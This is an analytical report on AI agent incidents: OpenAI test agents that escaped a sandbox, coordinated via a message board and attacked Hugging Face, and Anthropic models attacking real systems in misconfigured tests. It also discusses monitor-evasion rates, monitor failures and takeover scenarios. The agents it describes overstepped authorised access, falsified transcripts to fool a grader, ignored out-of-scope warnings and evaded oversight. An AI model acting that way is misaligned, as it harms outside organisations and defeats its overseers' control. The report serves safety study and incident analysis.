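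Transluce largely avoided this difficulty by studying real work. But a developer's ordinary sessions rarely contain the temptations that evaluators build into tests, so a low rate of acting against instructions in those sessions doesn't show how an agent would behave when tempted.

### What 1.9% means across 1,000 sessions

At a rate of 1.9%, about 19 of every 1,000 sessions would include severe monitor evasion, and a team would have an even chance of at least one case after about 36 sessions. Severe overselling would occur in 18 of every 1,000 sessions, possibly including some of the same ones. But if the 41 sessions from the most affected user are excluded, the expected number of evasions per 1,000 sessions falls to 11. At the rate in Transluce's own sessions, it would be less than one. A company would have to examine its own transcripts to know which figure is closest to its own rate.

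Rates also depend on whether they are measured per completion or per session. At Anthropic's rate of 0.01% per completion, a session of 500 independent completions would have an almost 5% chance of containing at least one instance, compared with Transluce's rate of 1.9% per session.

The opportunity to do harm affects the rate even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts, mainly from tests and training, found four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one in 120 million. But a model can't reach such systems without internet access, and only 9.2 million transcripts showed signs of it, so the rate among those is one in 2.3 million. In AISI's test, which gave Mythos 5 internet access and a hacking task, the model took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five.

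None of these rates measures the chance of a catastrophe. To calculate that from the 1.9%, we would also need the share of severe evasions that lead to catastrophe, which nobody knows. Even if none of the roughly 95 severe cases in SWE-chat did lasting damage, the true share could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That would mean anywhere from zero to about 600 catastrophes per million sessions, a range too wide to be useful.

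The worst outcomes may also come from behaviour that hardly ever occurs in ordinary sessions. A scheming agent would have little reason to reveal itself while fixing a date on an invoice. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better score on a test, not helping a developer with a bug.

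## What happened when OpenAI's agents ran unwatched for days?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their sandbox and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI noticed eleven days after agents in the test first reached the internet. The case is strong evidence that unwatched agents can knowingly do serious harm to outsiders, but weaker evidence that junior-level ability is enough, because these agents were expert hackers.

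### Two months of warnings

The behaviour first appeared in training. On 12 May, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one of the company's teams noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time.

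On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but a real attack is probably easy to mistake for part of the exercise when agents have been asked to hack.

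The agents' heavy traffic crashed the service on 4 July. Responders then discovered the administrator access, took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI had fixed the flaw it found but hadn't dealt with agents that cooperated and kept looking for another. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it on 27 June. People had seen nearly all the important signs before the attack, but nobody with the authority to stop the test had put them together.

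### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI restarted the test with tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Each had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

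Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. That evening, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt service and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that the total had passed 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

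The board also gave the agents a shared memory, so a plan could continue after the agent that made it had stopped running. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the newer agent then sent out hundreds of assignments. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with this newer agent.

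On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers. Over 90% of the agents already established on the board soon joined the attack. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and within another 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

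The attack slowed before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, and by early that day all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators had stopped. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### The damage and the discovery

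Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, the machines that serve its users. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They also took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. One agent changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, but nobody merged it. Agents also used other people's accounts and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, to store files and launch attacks.

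The damage was serious because it fell on outsiders. It could have been much worse, since administrator access would have allowed agents to delete or alter data that many other companies use. At least one agent noticed that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it continued the attack.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. This set off an alert on 19 July. A day later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. It disclosed its role on 21 July.

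### Why the agents attacked

In that first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. The investigators later found that most of them had attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how to fool an automated grader. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

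Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions to mislead the grader, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages.

The investigators studied motives by having AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. The categories overlap, and nobody had time to check the classifications in detail. The broad conclusion is still well supported because it also fits the messages and the order in which the agents worked.

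In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the case a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. It also fits Greenblatt's view that agents seek apparent success. However, some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that could help only the others. Some of them believed that the grader would fail them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained the main model to work with other agents, and believes this training carried over to unauthorised cooperation. The willingness to help may therefore have been a useful habit applied in the wrong setting, but it led the group to pursue aims that no single task required.

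The agents' behaviour was misalignment in the strict sense, because their reasoning shows they were not simply confused about what OpenAI wanted. One noted that the user had authorised an attack on the test's target but not on Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

### The agents that refused

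Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and judged this to be malicious activity. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away", including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

Other objections were narrower. One agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner and request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). The agent that vetoed it had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and first got data out of Hugging Face's servers. The agents evidently applied ethical limits to some tactics but not to others that did much more harm.

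No agent tried to warn a person, and in about 1,300 transcripts the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting the problem wasn't their job, and others saw no way to report it but didn't look for one. An agent that refuses to take part prevents only its own share of the harm. A company therefore can't rely on well-behaved agents to expose the others unless it trains them to report problems and gives them a way to do so.

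### What the investigators could examine

METR and Redwood Research had more access than outsiders usually get, but under strict limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis but took no payment. OpenAI gave them the transcripts and the contents of the board, and provided more data when the investigators pointed out gaps.

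The investigators had to concentrate on the period up to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the response. They also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI removed some details as trade secrets, but the investigators say they note any omission that is important to their conclusions.

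A more unusual weakness is that AI agents did much of the analysis, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They found no sign that it had lied, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. This matters less for the message count or the list of servers than for findings that something was rare, such as the conclusion that agents seldom tried to deceive people, since a biased or careless analyst could have missed the evidence.

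### How well the case fits the junior-level argument

The case most clearly supports the premise about checking, because the agents had days to act and OpenAI had chosen not to run its usual monitors on this test. It also shows that seeing a warning isn't enough, since staff had investigated the agents' activity in June and let the run continue.

Strong evidence also supports the premise that agents sometimes knowingly act against their principals' wishes, at least when they are stuck on an impossible task and have plenty of time. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Ordinary jobs can be impossible too, for example when a customer wants a feature that a system can't support, but they rarely come with instructions to hack something.

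These events fit the premise about permissions less closely, because OpenAI hadn't given the agents a developer's access. They started in a sandbox with a few tools and gained the rest of their access by using exposed credentials and finding previously unknown security flaws. A junior developer could use an exposed credential but couldn't find and combine several unknown flaws, so an agent limited to junior-level ability would probably have remained inside the sandbox.

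Once one agent had found a way in, though, the others needed much less skill to follow. Agents shared working tools and instructions on the board, and several reproduced an attack they hadn't invented. A few highly capable agents could therefore make many weaker ones dangerous. The incident isn't a direct test of this, because all the agents ran on strong models.

### Anthropic's incidents needed less skill

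After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found cases that fit the argument about junior-level ability more closely. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three, found among 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic identified a fourth in August. In every case, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and the internet was open.

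| Model | What it did to real systems | How it responded to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, copying user data and deleting records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
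| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept insisting that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realised that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic says that in the first three cases it found, Claude used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords and didn't exploit any complex vulnerabilities. The models didn't break out of containment either, and were able to harm outsiders with modest skill and an internet connection left open by mistake.

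These attacks also went unnoticed for longer than the one on Hugging Face. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it about seven months later. When Anthropic first contacted the organisations affected by the other three, the two it could reach hadn't detected anything.

The evidence about misalignment is less clear than in OpenAI's case, because Anthropic had told the models to attack a target and had misinformed them about the internet. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After more experiments, it now attributes them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked, stopping only when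 the evidence was unambiguous.

The internal model may also have stopped only by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the replays. In a recreation of another kind of misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved agents working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. METR has agreed to investigate all four, initially for eight weeks and with access to transcripts from outside the incident period, which is much more than it had at OpenAI.

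### Would the usual safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI argues its products are much safer than the agents in this test, which ran without the safeguards customers get. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when OpenAI added the harness and standing instructions from its products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

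These claims are plausible. The investigators weren't allowed to assess the safeguards formally, but they too thought it likely that OpenAI's filters for hacking would have blocked many of the agents' actions. If the 100-fold reduction applied equally to the 700 agents that joined the attack, only about seven would have remained, with far fewer others to recruit or learn from.

But OpenAI tested the safeguards on an incident it already understood, and it had used what it learned from that incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. So we can't tell from its results how well the same systems would detect a new kind of attack, or whether the monitors it had in early July would have worked. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had received one on 27 June.

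Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the company's own incidents, but its tests showed that a newer monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that works when agents openly describe an attack as unauthorised, as many of OpenAI's did, can still fail when an agent has convinced itself that the attack is harmless.

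The safeguards on models released to customers also don't protect a company from its own research models. OpenAI switched those safeguards off to measure what the models could do. Companies will keep needing such tests, so the sandbox and the people watching it have to be good enough without the safeguards.

### A warning shot, or a failure of containment?

Cotra, one of the three investigators, draws the most alarming conclusion. In a post quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, she says the attack was more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover", which would begin with the AI company itself. If agents become more cooperative, ambitious and deceptive by as much again as they recently have, she thinks they might try to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside the company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring.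 In late August, she expected frontier agents to be able to set up such an operation within about six months.

The 50% is only an impression, because nobody knows how many steps lie between this attack and a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and investigators found no plan that extended beyond it. But the agents pursued credentials and access that might be useful later, and they passed their work on to successors. Cotra is right that a group with more lasting aims could use the same methods. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes her as calling the incident "far more severe than I expected" in both the agents' motives and what they achieved.

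The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points to the days after 13 July, which the investigators couldn't examine. According to Platformer, he thinks the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents set up hidden copies inside OpenAI or removed their own weights, though he doubts they did. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew of and began rebuilding the affected systems. An independent investigation of that week would be the best way to settle the question.

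By contrast, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats the breach more as a containment failure than as the work of a new kind of attacker. He argues that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. He wrote at the end of July, before the investigators had reported on the agents' cooperation and motives, but their findings don't undermine his practical point, because a properly isolated sandbox would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents' motives. Isolation wouldn't, however, have made the agents any more trustworthy in places where they need access to do their work.

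OpenAI partly agrees with both views. It calls the incident a "warning shot", but also an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may be rare, but in some cases training had rewarded the agents for the kind of behaviour involved. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the main model's training runs, and that unauthorised communication became more serious.

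### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the main model and removed the package service from the research environment where the agents had run. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned run was still paused.

OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also training agents to stop and report when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unverified sources. This training addresses the cause more directly than better sandboxes do, but whether it works can only be judged from how agents behave in future.

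The run on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The most important change since then may be a new rule for on-call staff. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something concerning. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

If both steps go to plan, an agent could keep acting for about an hour after detection. A delay of that length would have been short enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which took most of a day to develop, but far too long to prevent a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS. OpenAI is therefore also working towards systems that stop severe cases automatically.
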